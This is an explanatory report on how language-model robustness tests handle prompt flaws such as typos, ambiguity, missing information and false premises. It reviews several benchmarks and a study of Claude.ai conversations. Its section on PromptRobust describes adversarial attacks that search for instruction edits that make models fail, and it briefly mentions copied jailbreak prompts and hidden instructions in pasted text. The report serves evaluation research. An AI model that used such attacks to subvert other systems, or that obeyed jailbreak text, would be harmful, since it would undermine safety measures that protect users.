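# Prompt flaws other than typos, and how robustness tests of language models can cover them

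## Robustness tests and the kinds of prompt flaw

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes a response to a prompt, the text a user sends. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These questions tend to be complete, grammatical and about things that exist. Users' questions often lack at least one of these qualities. People type fast on phones, write in a second language, leave out what seems obvious to them, and sometimes ask about something that doesn't exist.

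*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as consistent performance and adherence to intended behaviour despite variation in the input, including natural noise, paraphrase, incomplete information and deliberate attack. This definition is broad, because these variations call for different behaviour. A model should answer a misspelled question as if it were spelled correctly, but it should not answer a question that lacks essential information as if it were complete.

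A *prompt flaw*, then, is any feature of a user's request that makes the intended request harder to recover, or impossible to fulfil as written. (Dialect is not error. It comes in because models may handle it worse.)

### What a robustness test does

A basic robustness test starts with a *clean prompt*, the unflawed version of a request, for which the tester knows the right answer. The tester makes a controlled change to it, called a *perturbation*, then runs the model on both versions and compares the scores.

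*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library from Amazon that does this with little setup. The library makes several perturbed copies of each input by replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours, capitalising random letters, or adding and removing spaces. It then scores the model's output on the original and on each copy, and averages the differences. This is called "semantic robustness" in the library, although all three methods work on characters. Such tests are common; *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), which presents a new model architecture, checks robustness with five character-level changes. From here on, *typo* means a character-level typing error: a letter replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped. Random capitals and stray spaces strictly fall outside that definition, but testers often run them alongside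 typos.

To compare models, a tester needs a number that allows for where each model started. The usual one is the *relative drop*:

relative drop = 1 − (score on flawed prompts ÷ score on clean prompts)

A model that scores 80 on clean prompts and 72 on flawed ones has a relative drop of 1 − 72/80, or 10%. A weaker model that falls from 40 to 32 loses the same 8 points, but its relative drop is 20%. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of deliberately damaged prompts, uses this formula because absolute drops mean little when baselines differ so much between models and tasks. A negative value means that the model did better on the damaged prompts, as GPT-4 did on one of the benchmark's datasets, where it averaged −0.03.

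The relative drop in accuracy can understate the effect of a perturbation. It compares totals, so gains and losses cancel. If a model loses ten correct answers under perturbation and gains ten others, the drop is zero even though its behaviour changed on twenty questions. The measure also ignores guessing. On yes/no questions, a fall from 80% to 50% is a relative drop of only 37.5%, even though 50% is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

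The fmeval library avoids the cancelling by averaging absolute differences, so gains and losses both increase the result. In a sample report in Schwöbel and colleagues' paper, a weak model scores about 0.075 on a set of yes/no questions and has a "performance change" of about 0.096. A change bigger than the starting score is only possible if some of the perturbed copies scored higher than the originals. The figure therefore measures instability rather than a drop in performance.

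*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large benchmark, uses a third method that is stricter than the other two. It takes the model's worst result across all the perturbed versions of an item. If a model correctly answers the clean question and four of five misspelled copies, an average gives it 80% credit on the copies, while the worst case gives it none. Robustness figures from different sources are therefore hard to compare without knowing which formula produced them.

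### The assumption that the answer has not changed

All of this arithmetic depends on the right answer being the same before and after the prompt is changed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made this assumption explicit in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. In its invariance test, the tester applies a "label-preserving" perturbation (one that doesn't change the right answer) and expects the model's prediction to stay the same. For instance, swapping two neighbouring letters in a tweet should not make the model classify a complaint as praise.

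In its original form, the test only compares two outputs, so it needs no answer key. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts the method to large language models, notes that the test checks the relation between the outputs, not whether either is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice therefore passes. Tests that report a relative drop do have an answer key, so *invariance test* here means a test that changes the prompt, keeps the same reference answer and expects the same result.

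*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, states the assumption most exactly. It defines a set of perturbations as label-preserving if the true answer to the original question remains correct after every one of them. This condition concerns the question and its answer, not the model. The paper also adds a control that removes the part of the image that holds the evidence. If the model was relying on that evidence, its support for the correct answer should fall.

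The assumption often fails for perturbations that replace words. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 adults to judge the sentiment of original and perturbed texts. They gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the perturbed texts, so people share part of any model's drop in accuracy on the perturbed texts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a shared task in fooling text classifiers. In a manual check, only 11% of the altered texts had kept their meaning; one alteration, for example, turned a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid". The automatic similarity scores had not detected this problem.

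Zhu and colleagues got a better result. Human judges accepted at least 85% of their prompts, but the check was small, with five evaluators and a sample of 100 prompts. The judges accepted an instruction to "deciRe if it is grammXatically correct", but rejected one with no spelling mistakes in which "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" had become "pause between" them.

### One request with six flaws

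The rest of the discussion uses one example: "Which train from York should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday?"

Suppose the model has the timetable, in which the 8:14 from York arrives at 8:38 and the next train, the 8:40, arrives at 9:04. If the traveller wants the latest suitable train, the right answer is the 8:14. The prompt doesn't state that preference. Even a clean prompt leaves something open, and the tester has to settle it before there can be a reference answer.

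| Flaw | Prompt | A right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which train from York should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday? | Names the 8:14 |
| Typos | Which trian from York shoud I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Firday? | Names the 8:14 |
| Second-language grammar | From York which train I must take for arrive Leeds before 9 in morning this Friday? | Names the 8:14 |
| Ambiguity | Which train from York should I take to reach Leeds by 9 on Friday? | Asks whether 9 means morning or evening, or answers for both |
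| Missing information | Which train should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday? | Asks where the journey starts |
| False premise | Which platform does the York to Leeds sleeper train leave from this Friday? | Points out that no such sleeper runs |
| Conflicting instructions | Which train from York should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday? Name one train only, and list three. | Points out the conflict, or follows one instruction and tells the user which |

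A request is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings that call for different answers. It is *underspecified* if it omits information the model needs to choose among acceptable responses, or to answer at all. The two overlap, since "by 9 on Friday" is ambiguous because the writer left out "a.m.", but an ambiguous request has a short list of possible readings, whereas a missing detail such as a departure city could be anything. A *false premise* is an untrue assumption in the request. A *clarifying question* is a question the model asks the user before, or instead of, answering.

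### Wording flaws and content flaws

The typos and the second-language grammar don't change what a right response is, but the other four flaws do. A *wording flaw* is a flaw in how the request is expressed that leaves its meaning recoverable, so the right response stays the same. A *content flaw* is a flaw in what the request says or omits, and it can change the right response. This division is the reference's own, though parts of it have precedents.

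*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* separates invariance, where the perturbation keeps the meaning and the output should stay the same, from equivariance, where the perturbation changes the meaning and the output should change with it. The benchmark measures invariance on 14 of its 16 scenarios and equivariance on two, because nobody has a general procedure for changing a question's meaning and working out the new answer at the same time. Ribeiro and colleagues' counterpart to equivariance is the directional expectation test, in which the tester expects the prediction to change in a certain way.

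Neither kind of test quite fits a content flaw, because both require the model's output to change to another definite output, or at least in a known direction. When York is removed from the prompt, the right response is no longer a train but a question to the user. Grading that question takes judgement, so testers may use a second language model as the grader (an *LLM judge*) and another to play the user (a *user simulator*).

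An invariance test on a content flaw scores the worse response higher. If the test deletes "from York" but keeps "the 8:14" as the reference answer, a model that asks where the traveller is starting from scores zero, while one that happens to guess York gets full marks. The relative drop would then rank the guessing model as more robust.

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defects into six groups according to the aspect of the prompt they affect. Ambiguous, underspecified and conflicting instructions fall under "specification and intent", incorrect facts under "input and content", and typos under "structure and formatting", along with unclosed code blocks. The scheme is meant for developers repairing prompts in their own software, and it gives a remedy for each defect. It is less useful to testers because "structure and formatting" combines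 typos, which should not change the model's answer, with missing information about the output format, which may be a reason for the model to ask for clarification.

### Hard cases

The labels "typo" and "grammar error" describe how a flaw arose. They don't settle which side of the line it falls on.

A typo can turn a prompt into a well-formed request for something else. A user who means to type "Which trains can I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m.?" might hit a stray *t* after "can", which the phone's autocorrect turns into "can't", so the prompt requests the opposite list. Similarly, one wrong key can change the year in "How many passengers used Leeds station in 2019?" to 2018. Both years have a correct figure, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the prompt alone. A tester who keeps the old reference answer will mark the model wrong for correctly answering the question it received. These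 are content flaws, and a program that adds random character errors to a test set can produce them without anyone noticing.

Context can make such a case count as a flaw of wording again. If the user had written "Which trains can't I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m.? I'll book whichever is cheapest", a careful reader would work out that "can't" was a slip. The classification depends on whether a reader can recover the intended request from the whole prompt.

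Grammar errors can also make a prompt ambiguous. German has one word, *bis*, for both "by" and "until", and a German speaker might write "Which train I can take to Leeds until 9 in the morning?" If 9 is the latest time of arrival, the answer is the 8:14. If it is the latest time of departure, the 8:40 is also a correct answer, but a traveller who needs to arrive by 9 would be late. Because the grammar error creates a second reading with a different answer, it is also an ambiguity. The second-language version in the table has a milder case. It says "before 9" where the clean prompt has "by 9", which makes no difference on the timetable above but would if a train arrived at exactly 9:00.

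So the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate whether it changes the right answer. The second-language version rearranges most of the sentence, but 8:14 is still right. Changing the "9" in the clean prompt to an "8" alters only one character and makes 8:14 useless. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows the same thing in images, where two perturbations can have the same mathematical size even though one is invisible to people and the other changes what the picture shows. A classifier trained to ignore every change of that size would also have to ignore the second.

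Whether a flaw is one of wording or of content depends on how it affects the right answer, not on the kind of edit. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) points out that inserting random words generally leaves a text's topic alone but changes whether the text is grammatical, so the same edit can preserve the answer in one task and change it in another. Similarly, a model should look past the typos in the misspelled train question when a user sends it as a question, but if the user pastes it under the instruction "Correct the spelling", the typos are what the user is asking about. A tester can only tell which kind of flaw it is by checking the answer against the changed prompt.

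## How common each kind of flaw is in real use

A robustness test is more useful if it covers the flaws that people's prompts contain. One very large recent study measures how often prompts lack information. Several counts exist for misspellings, but most come from search engines rather than chatbots. Most other kinds of flaw have no reliable count.

### Missing information in Claude conversations

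The best evidence on content flaws comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford study used a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer chat website of the AI company Anthropic, dating from 25 April to 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never read the conversations. They wrote questions, and a language model in Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, answered them for each conversation. Clio then gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations.

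One question was whether the conversation contained *friction*, meaning anything that hinders or slows the user's progress towards a goal. Friction isn't always bad, because it includes rounds of clarification as well as misunderstandings and wrong outputs. The model found friction in 49.7% of conversations and then described where it came from.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
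|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Underspecified request, made worse by the model's misreading | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone (limited capability, invented facts and so on) | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| A user with adversarial intent | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The middle column comes from the paper, and the last column is the middle column multiplied by 0.497. Underspecification therefore played a part in about 30% of all conversations (0.497 × (0.188 + 0.420) = 0.302).

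The 42.0% is the less reliable part of that sum. The labelling instructions included a question about whether the friction came from the user, the AI or both, and suggested "Mutual misalignment" as a possible group name, so this group may include some conversations in which both sides went wrong for other reasons. Underspecification on its own accounts for only 9% of conversations.

Typos and poor grammar have no row in the table. Underspecification and adversarial intent make up all of the friction that the study attributes to the user alone. This is only weak evidence that current chatbots mostly understand prompts despite wording flaws. The instructions gave three examples of user-side causes (an underspecified prompt, ambiguous intent and an incorrect assumption), and a model given these examples is less likely to label spelling as a cause.

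Shao and colleagues also had the model rate how specific users' language was. The most common score was 2 and the mean was 2.74. The main text describes a five-point scale, but the appendix gives six points, and the team says it added the sixth to discourage the model from defaulting to 3. On the six-point scale, a 2 means the request gives a general direction but lacks precision, and a 3 means key constraints are still missing. The typical request is therefore vague but not necessarily flawed, because someone who would be happy with any poem about autumn has no constraints to give. Users were 1.21 times as specific in high-stakes tasks, such as legal filings, as in throwaway ones.

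The study also looked at what users did next. If someone asks for a train to Leeds and the model assumes the wrong starting point, the user can *repair* the misunderstanding ("I'm starting from York") or *reformulate* the request ("What's the best train to get to Leeds?"). Users tried repair in about half of the conversations with friction, and 61.8% of those conversations ended productively, meaning the friction led to clarification, learning or a better output. The rate was slightly higher, 67.1%, when users asked the model a question to find out where the misunderstanding lay.

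Reformulation was rarer (22.3%) and more often unproductive than the other strategies. Conversations ended unproductively in 19.8% of cases where the user only changed the wording, and in 40.4% where the user tried again after removing an image. This would make sense if the trouble was usually missing information, since the reworded question still doesn't mention York. But users may also reword a request when the model can't do the task at all. One group in the study reformulated because the model couldn't open a link, which better phrasing wouldn't have fixed.

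### How much weight the 30% can bear

The labels are the weakest part of the study. For each question, the researchers took ten conversations from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared their own labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the labels matched completely. Because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations, the final 100% is not an estimate of accuracy. Even ten out of ten on fresh conversations would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a labeller that is right 74% of the time would get that score about once in twenty tries.

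A further check on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the labels were spread across the categories rather than concentrated in one, but not whether they were correct. Privacy rules prevented anyone from checking individual labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer tasks that the model does with less supervision. People may write differently in those products or to another company's chatbot.

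Most importantly for robustness testing, the study counts only flaws that caused visible trouble. If the model guesses York and the traveller is in York, or if it guesses wrong and the traveller doesn't notice, there is no friction. The share of conversations with an underspecified request could therefore be well above 30%. The share of individual prompts also differs, because a twelve-turn conversation counts in full if one turn goes wrong.

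### Which defects ordinary users can cause

The taxonomy of prompt defects by Tian and colleagues covers many more kinds of flaw but gives no frequencies. It is based on research papers and on prompting guidelines from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not on a sample of prompts. Chat users can produce many of the same defects as developers.

| Category | Examples | Can a chat user cause it? |
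|---|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Make it better", with no criteria; a summary "with extensive detail" | Yes |
| Input and content | A false statement about what some code does; hidden instructions in pasted text | Yes, though hidden instructions are mainly a security problem |
| Structure and formatting | Typos; three tasks in one prompt; no separation between the developer's instructions and the user's text | The first two |
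| Context and memory | "This fix didn't solve the issue", after several fixes; early instructions that no longer fit in the model's input | Yes, though the software decides what to keep |
| Performance and efficiency | Twenty full code files in one prompt | Sometimes, but the main harm is cost and delay |
| Maintainability and engineering | Prompts written permanently into a program; untested changes to them | No |

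Single-question tests are most likely to overlook flaws in the context and memory category. If a model has listed three trains and the user replies "Is that one direct?", the message is ambiguous only because of what came before it. Shao and colleagues can catch such cases because their labeling model reads the whole conversation, but they don't count them separately.

### Typos and the 14% figure

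About 14% of health search queries contain typos, according to a figure that Joshi (2026) uses to motivate an experiment on language models in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. The reference cited for it is *A Frequency-based Technique to Improve the Spelling Suggestion Rank in Medical Queries* (Crowell, Zeng and colleagues, 2004). That paper is about spell-checking for people who search for health information, and it is much older than today's chatbots.

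*Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* (Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues, 2014) covers a larger set of health searches. It checked the most frequent searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's website between 2011 and 2013 against a dictionary of 275,270 words. About 31% of the distinct queries contained a misspelling. Counting each query as often as people had searched for it lowered the share to about 12%, which is similar to the figure from the smaller count. The share fell because people mostly spell popular queries correctly, while each different misspelling adds another distinct query. Searches from phones and tablets contained slightly fewer misspellings than those from computers, perhaps because of autocomplete.

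Neither percentage applies to chatbots, because chat messages can be much longer than the searches, which averaged about three words. If 12% of three-word queries contain an error, and errors occur independently, then about 4% of words contain one. At that rate, 47% of fifteen-word messages would contain at least one error.

Singh (2026), in *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems*, reports a far higher figure for longer messages. Of 104 questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, 61.5% contained at least one spelling error, compared with an estimated 2% of health queries from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This contrast is doubtful because Singh's method found a likely correction for only 18.1% of the words it flagged. The method flags words that appear in neither a medical vocabulary nor an assessor's clean rewrite of the question, then looks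 in the rewrite for a word at most two letter changes away. The other flagged words may be abbreviations, informal expressions or errors too big to match.

Singh multiplies the autocomplete figure by that 18.1% but seems not to have done the same for the library questions. The paper counts 1.60 errors per question, or about 166 in total, and 18.1% of 166 is 30. At most 30 of the 104 questions, or 29%, would then contain a confirmed misspelling. The true share could be higher, since the assessor's rewrite may have left out the word the user misspelled.

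*PromptSet* (2024) comes closest to counting typos in prompts for language models, although it covers prompts that programmers wrote as part of their software. A spell-checker flagged nearly 28,000 possible errors, or 16,989 after capitalised words and words with underscores were removed. Two authors checked 200 of the remaining ones by hand and judged only 33–40% to be real errors. From that rate, *PromptSet* estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

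There is still no reliable count of typos in ordinary chatbot prompts. Comparing 12% or one in eight with the 30% from Claude.ai doesn't show that missing information is the more common flaw, because the spelling studies try to count every error, while Shao and colleagues count only omissions that led to trouble.

### What public chat logs can and can't show

Testers can use public chat logs both to count the remaining flaws and as a source of prompts. WildChat holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, 478,498 of them in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareLM are two other large collections. Nobody seems to have published a count of typos, grammar errors or fragments in any of the three.

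Even a careful count of flaws in WildChat would describe an unusual group of users. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) notes that they are mostly people comfortable with interfaces built on an API, the connection software uses to reach a model. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the log, found a higher share of toxic messages than in other datasets. It also found many jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules) that users had copied word for word from the internet. Any typo in a popular jailbreak would be counted once for every user who pasted it.

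*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that in a random sample of 1,000 WildChat prompts, 61.9% asked for help with writing and only 6.3% for factual information. The rate of flaws across all WildChat prompts would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in factual questions.

Researchers also tend to clean logs before analysing them, which can remove flawed prompts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations that WildChat tags as unclassifiable, including those with inputs too ambiguous to categorise. That is reasonable for a study of how conversations fail, but an ambiguity rate calculated from the remaining conversations would be too low.

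### Flaws without a reliable count

The first difficulty in measuring how common grammar errors are is deciding what counts as one. *ErAConD* (2021) is a set of conversations between intermediate learners of English and a chatbot, with corrections by human annotators. The annotators ranked errors by how much they hinder understanding, and did not treat informal spellings and abbreviations as significant, assuming the writer chose them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares real users with user simulators, instead runs a rule-based checker over the messages and counts potential errors. The two methods could give very different rates for the same messages, particularly if the messages are casual.

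Shao and colleagues labelled 81.5% of conversations as "blunt", meaning that the user wrote terse commands or bare requests with no softening language. This figure is not a count of fragments, because a blunt request can be a complete and grammatical sentence, such as "Name the next train to Leeds".

There is one very small study of language mixing, *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), in which 20 people talked to a GPT model about university matters and about culture. They averaged 0.05 language switches each in the university conversation (one switch in the whole group) and 0.70 in the cultural one. With so few switches, this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.103), but the drop in the share of English, from 99.0% to 87.1%, was (p = 0.004). If topic has this much influence, a single rate of language mixing would not mean much. There is no count of how often people use dialect.

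Ambiguous requests, false premises and contradictory instructions don't have reliable counts either. The instructions for labelling friction mentioned ambiguous intent and incorrect assumptions, but the published breakdown doesn't list either one separately. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* comes closest to giving a rate for false premises. It reports at least one misconception in 450 of 754 WildChat conversations about Python code (60%). Those 754 conversations remained after filtering, so 60% is not a rate for programming chats in general, let alone for all prompts. The misconceptions are also about the assistant itself, and a user can be wrong about what a chatbot can do without including that mistake in the request.

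## How typo-based tests work and what they find

Nobody has a reliable count of typos in chatbot prompts, so anyone who builds a typo test has to decide how many errors to add, what kind to use, and where to put them. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of model.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo, a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitates the slips people make on a physical keyboard. It covers 12 languages and works as follows:

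1. **Set the number of typos.** The tester picks a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words. The train question has 15 words, so a rate of 20% gives it three typos.
2. **Pick a word.** A word's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to get one as a four-letter word. The program skips one-letter words and numbers.
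3. **Pick a position.** The first letter never changes. The weight then rises steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last, so in "train" the *n* is twice as likely to change as the *r*.
4. **Pick an operation.** Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a 28.25% chance, and insertion has 15.25%. Replacements and insertions use the key directly to the left or right. Transpositions only swap letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
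5. **Repeat.** The program halves the chosen word's weight, to spread the typos out, and continues until it reaches the target or runs out of attempts.

The misspelled train question from earlier fits these rules. "Trian" and "Firday" each swap two letters typed with different hands, and "shoud" drops a letter.

MulTypo doesn't change numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three" and "million", so the "9" in the train question can't become an "8". Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, but changing a number would change the problem. Other words are less protected, so deleting one letter can turn "coats" into "cats" in a maths problem.

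The typos go into the test item and never into the instruction. In the maths test, the problem gets typos but "Let's think step by step" does not. In the reading test, the passage, the question and the answer options all get typos, as do the three worked examples that normally come before each question, although their answers stay correct. These examples show the model how to answer misspelled questions, which is help that a chatbot user's message rarely includes.

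### Whether the typos look natural

To check how natural MulTypo's typos look, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences as natural or unnatural. Half of the sentences had typos from MulTypo, and the other half had typos made with the same four operations but without the keyboard rules (*layout-blind* noise). In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.0 against 6.6.

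This is weaker support than it looks, because the instructions gave "errors influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural typos, and that feature is what separates MulTypo from the layout-blind noise. A language model that repeated the exercise mostly agreed with the human judges, but it had the same instructions. Also, 9 of the 15 judges for Georgian and 8 of the 15 for Armenian described themselves as non-native speakers with basic skills.

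### Results by task, model and language

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Half were base models, which are trained only to continue text, and half were the instruction-tuned versions of those models.

At a 10% typo rate, the instruction-tuned models' scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9% in relative terms, averaged over tasks and languages. Larger Gemma and OLMo models had smaller relative drops than smaller ones, but Qwen's smallest and largest models both dropped 5.7% and its middle one dropped 8.2%. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more robust.

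The damage also depended on the task. On XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. On MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages, its accuracy fell from about 40 on clean problems to about 27 at a 70% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm reasoning more than simple classification.

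Guessing makes that conclusion less secure. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 33%. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, gemma-3-4b-it (the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma) fell from 55.8 to 43.2 on XNLI and from 53.8 to 38.8 on MGSM, relative drops of 23% and 28%. By that measure, typos hurt performance slightly more on maths. But only 22.5 of the 55.8 points on XNLI were above the guessing level, and the model lost 56% of those. Guessing hardly helps with maths, so the 28% drop needs no such correction. For this model, at least, typos therefore hurt performance more on the sentence task than on maths.

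The maths test also limited each answer to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short for a step-by-step solution, so some answers may have been marked wrong because they were cut off.

Typos generally did less harm in English, French and German than in languages with other scripts. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali, and Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian but did 2% better in English. However, Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic, which contradicts Zhao and colleagues' description of English as consistently among the most robust languages.

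### The same typo rate can do very different damage

Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of typos on gemma-3-4b-it in English, French, German and Hindi. One was MulTypo, another was the layout-blind noise, and the third was WikiTypo, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The model's scores on MGSM were:

| Typo rate | Layout-blind noise | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
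|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At a 40% typo rate, the model scores 42.7 with one typo generator and 26.0 with another, so the rate means little unless testers also report how they generated the typos.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with MulTypo because their training data contained similar human errors. This is plausible but may be only part of the explanation. MulTypo protects numbers, whereas the layout-blind noise is described only as lacking the keyboard rules. If that noise could alter numbers, some of the 16.7-point gap would come from problems whose answers had changed. The gap is far larger on maths than on any other task, as one would expect if altered numbers were part of the cause.

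It's also unclear how close MulTypo comes to real errors. In Zhao and colleagues' results, which cover five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo had the smallest effect of the three typo sources in 12 of 15 comparisons, although they write that its effect generally lies between those of the other two. MulTypo may be too gentle, but WikiTypo may be too harsh a standard for typos because it also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning.

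Results also depend on the measure used. Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, concluded that language models, except LLaMa, are "quite robust" to noisy text. They compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and found that GPT's were nearly the same for clean and corrupted text (a similarity of 95 to 98 out of 100 in sentences by learners and native speakers). But a similar embedding doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Some of their perturbations replaced words with antonyms, which can reverse a question's meaning. The "GPT" in this comparison was a model that only produces embeddings and doesn't answer questions.

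### PromptRobust was never only a typo test

PromptRobust, the 2023 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, damages the instruction and leaves the test item clean, the opposite of what MulTypo does. The same instruction is used for a whole dataset, so one bad edit can affect hundreds of answers. The benchmark also searches for edits that make the model fail, so its results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary typos. This search takes about 100 passes through the data per damaged prompt.

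Only two of its seven attacks use typos:

| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | BertAttack | Replaces words with synonyms or words that fit the context | 33% |
| Word | TextFooler | The same, by a different method | 31% |
| Semantic | Translated instructions | Uses instructions written in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |
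| Character | TextBugger | Adds typos | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Adds typos | 17% |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds random strings of ten letters and digits | 12% |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds phrases such as "and true is true" | 11% |

Replacing words hurt performance the most, but it is also the change most likely to alter a prompt's meaning. Zhu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they leave out the prompts that people judged unacceptable.

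The result for translated instructions is more relevant to prompt flaws in general, because these instructions contained no deliberate errors yet lowered performance about as much as typos did. They don't directly test second-language writing, since a translation can be fluent, and they don't show how phrasing errors compare with misspellings in translation prompts.

The ranking is also an average over very different models. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure may be too low. Attacking it directly cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused prompts made to attack ChatGPT, and damaged prompts transferred poorly between models.

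Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, worked examples raised scores for Gemma and Qwen but did not improve robustness. These results are compatible because clean examples show the model what the task is when the instruction is damaged, but when the question itself is damaged, examples of other questions can't reveal the intended wording.

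### How small surface edits became the standard check

Amazon's fmeval library tests robustness much more narrowly than PromptRobust, and its goals may explain why. Schwöbel and colleagues wanted a "minimal set of evaluation with maximal coverage" that people without expertise could run in a few clicks. Surface edits suit this aim because a program can apply them to any English text, including a company's own data, and the existing reference answers still work. A test of ambiguous or incomplete requests would need new prompts and new criteria for a good response.

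The library takes its keyboard typos, random capitals and stray spaces from NL-Augmenter, an existing collection of programs that alter text. For open-ended writing, which has no reference answer, it measures the share of words that would have to change to turn the original output into the new one. By this measure, "this is a cat" differs by 25% from both "this is a dog" and "here is a cat", so harmless rewording counts as instability.

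In August 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, still gave these three edits as its examples of how it checks robustness, and it lets the user choose which to apply. Some other tools cover more ways of wording a request. For example, Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Auditor* describes a program that has a second language model paraphrase the prompt, though the paraphrase is still meant to ask for the same thing.

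Counting changes in both directions, as fmeval does, would also be useful in safety tests. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found that small flaws such as typos and paraphrases made several open models' safety behaviour unstable in both directions, with some unsafe responses turning into refusals.

### Japanese input errors

The character-level tests above all treat a typo as a change to a letter or two. In Japanese, a typo can change much more, because people usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters and software called an *input method editor* converts it into Japanese characters. If someone types *sanak* instead of *sanka* ("participation"), the software may produce a nonsense string. Even when the typing is correct, the software can choose the wrong word, because *sanka* is also the pronunciation of "oxidation".

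Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions with five such errors:

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.609 |
| Wrong key | *noseru* ("place on") typed as *nosetu* | 0.542 |
| Two keys in the wrong order | *sanka* typed as *sanak* | 0.562 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | "participation" becomes "oxidation" | 0.605 |
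| English word typed in Japanese mode | "minecraft" becomes a mix of Japanese and Latin characters | 0.609 |
| Wide characters | "AI" in letters twice the usual width | 0.610 |

Typing a wrong key caused a relative drop of 11%, while substituting a real but wrong word caused a drop of less than 1%. The smaller drop for wrong words is surprising, because a word like "oxidation" gives a sentence a new meaning and a nonsense string doesn't. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually gave enough context. In one example, "as of 2024, currently" became "2024, original sin", but the question was still recognisably about which Nintendo console had an eight-button controller. The answer options, which were unaltered, would also have helped.

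Another possible explanation is that many questions didn't change. The program took its wrong words from a fixed list of words that sound alike, so it couldn't alter a question that contained none of them. On the 128 common-sense questions, same-sound errors didn't change any model's score by more than one question, whereas wrong-key errors lowered scores by an average of 15 questions. The near-zero effects of the last two errors may have the same explanation, since those errors can only alter questions that contain Latin letters or digits.

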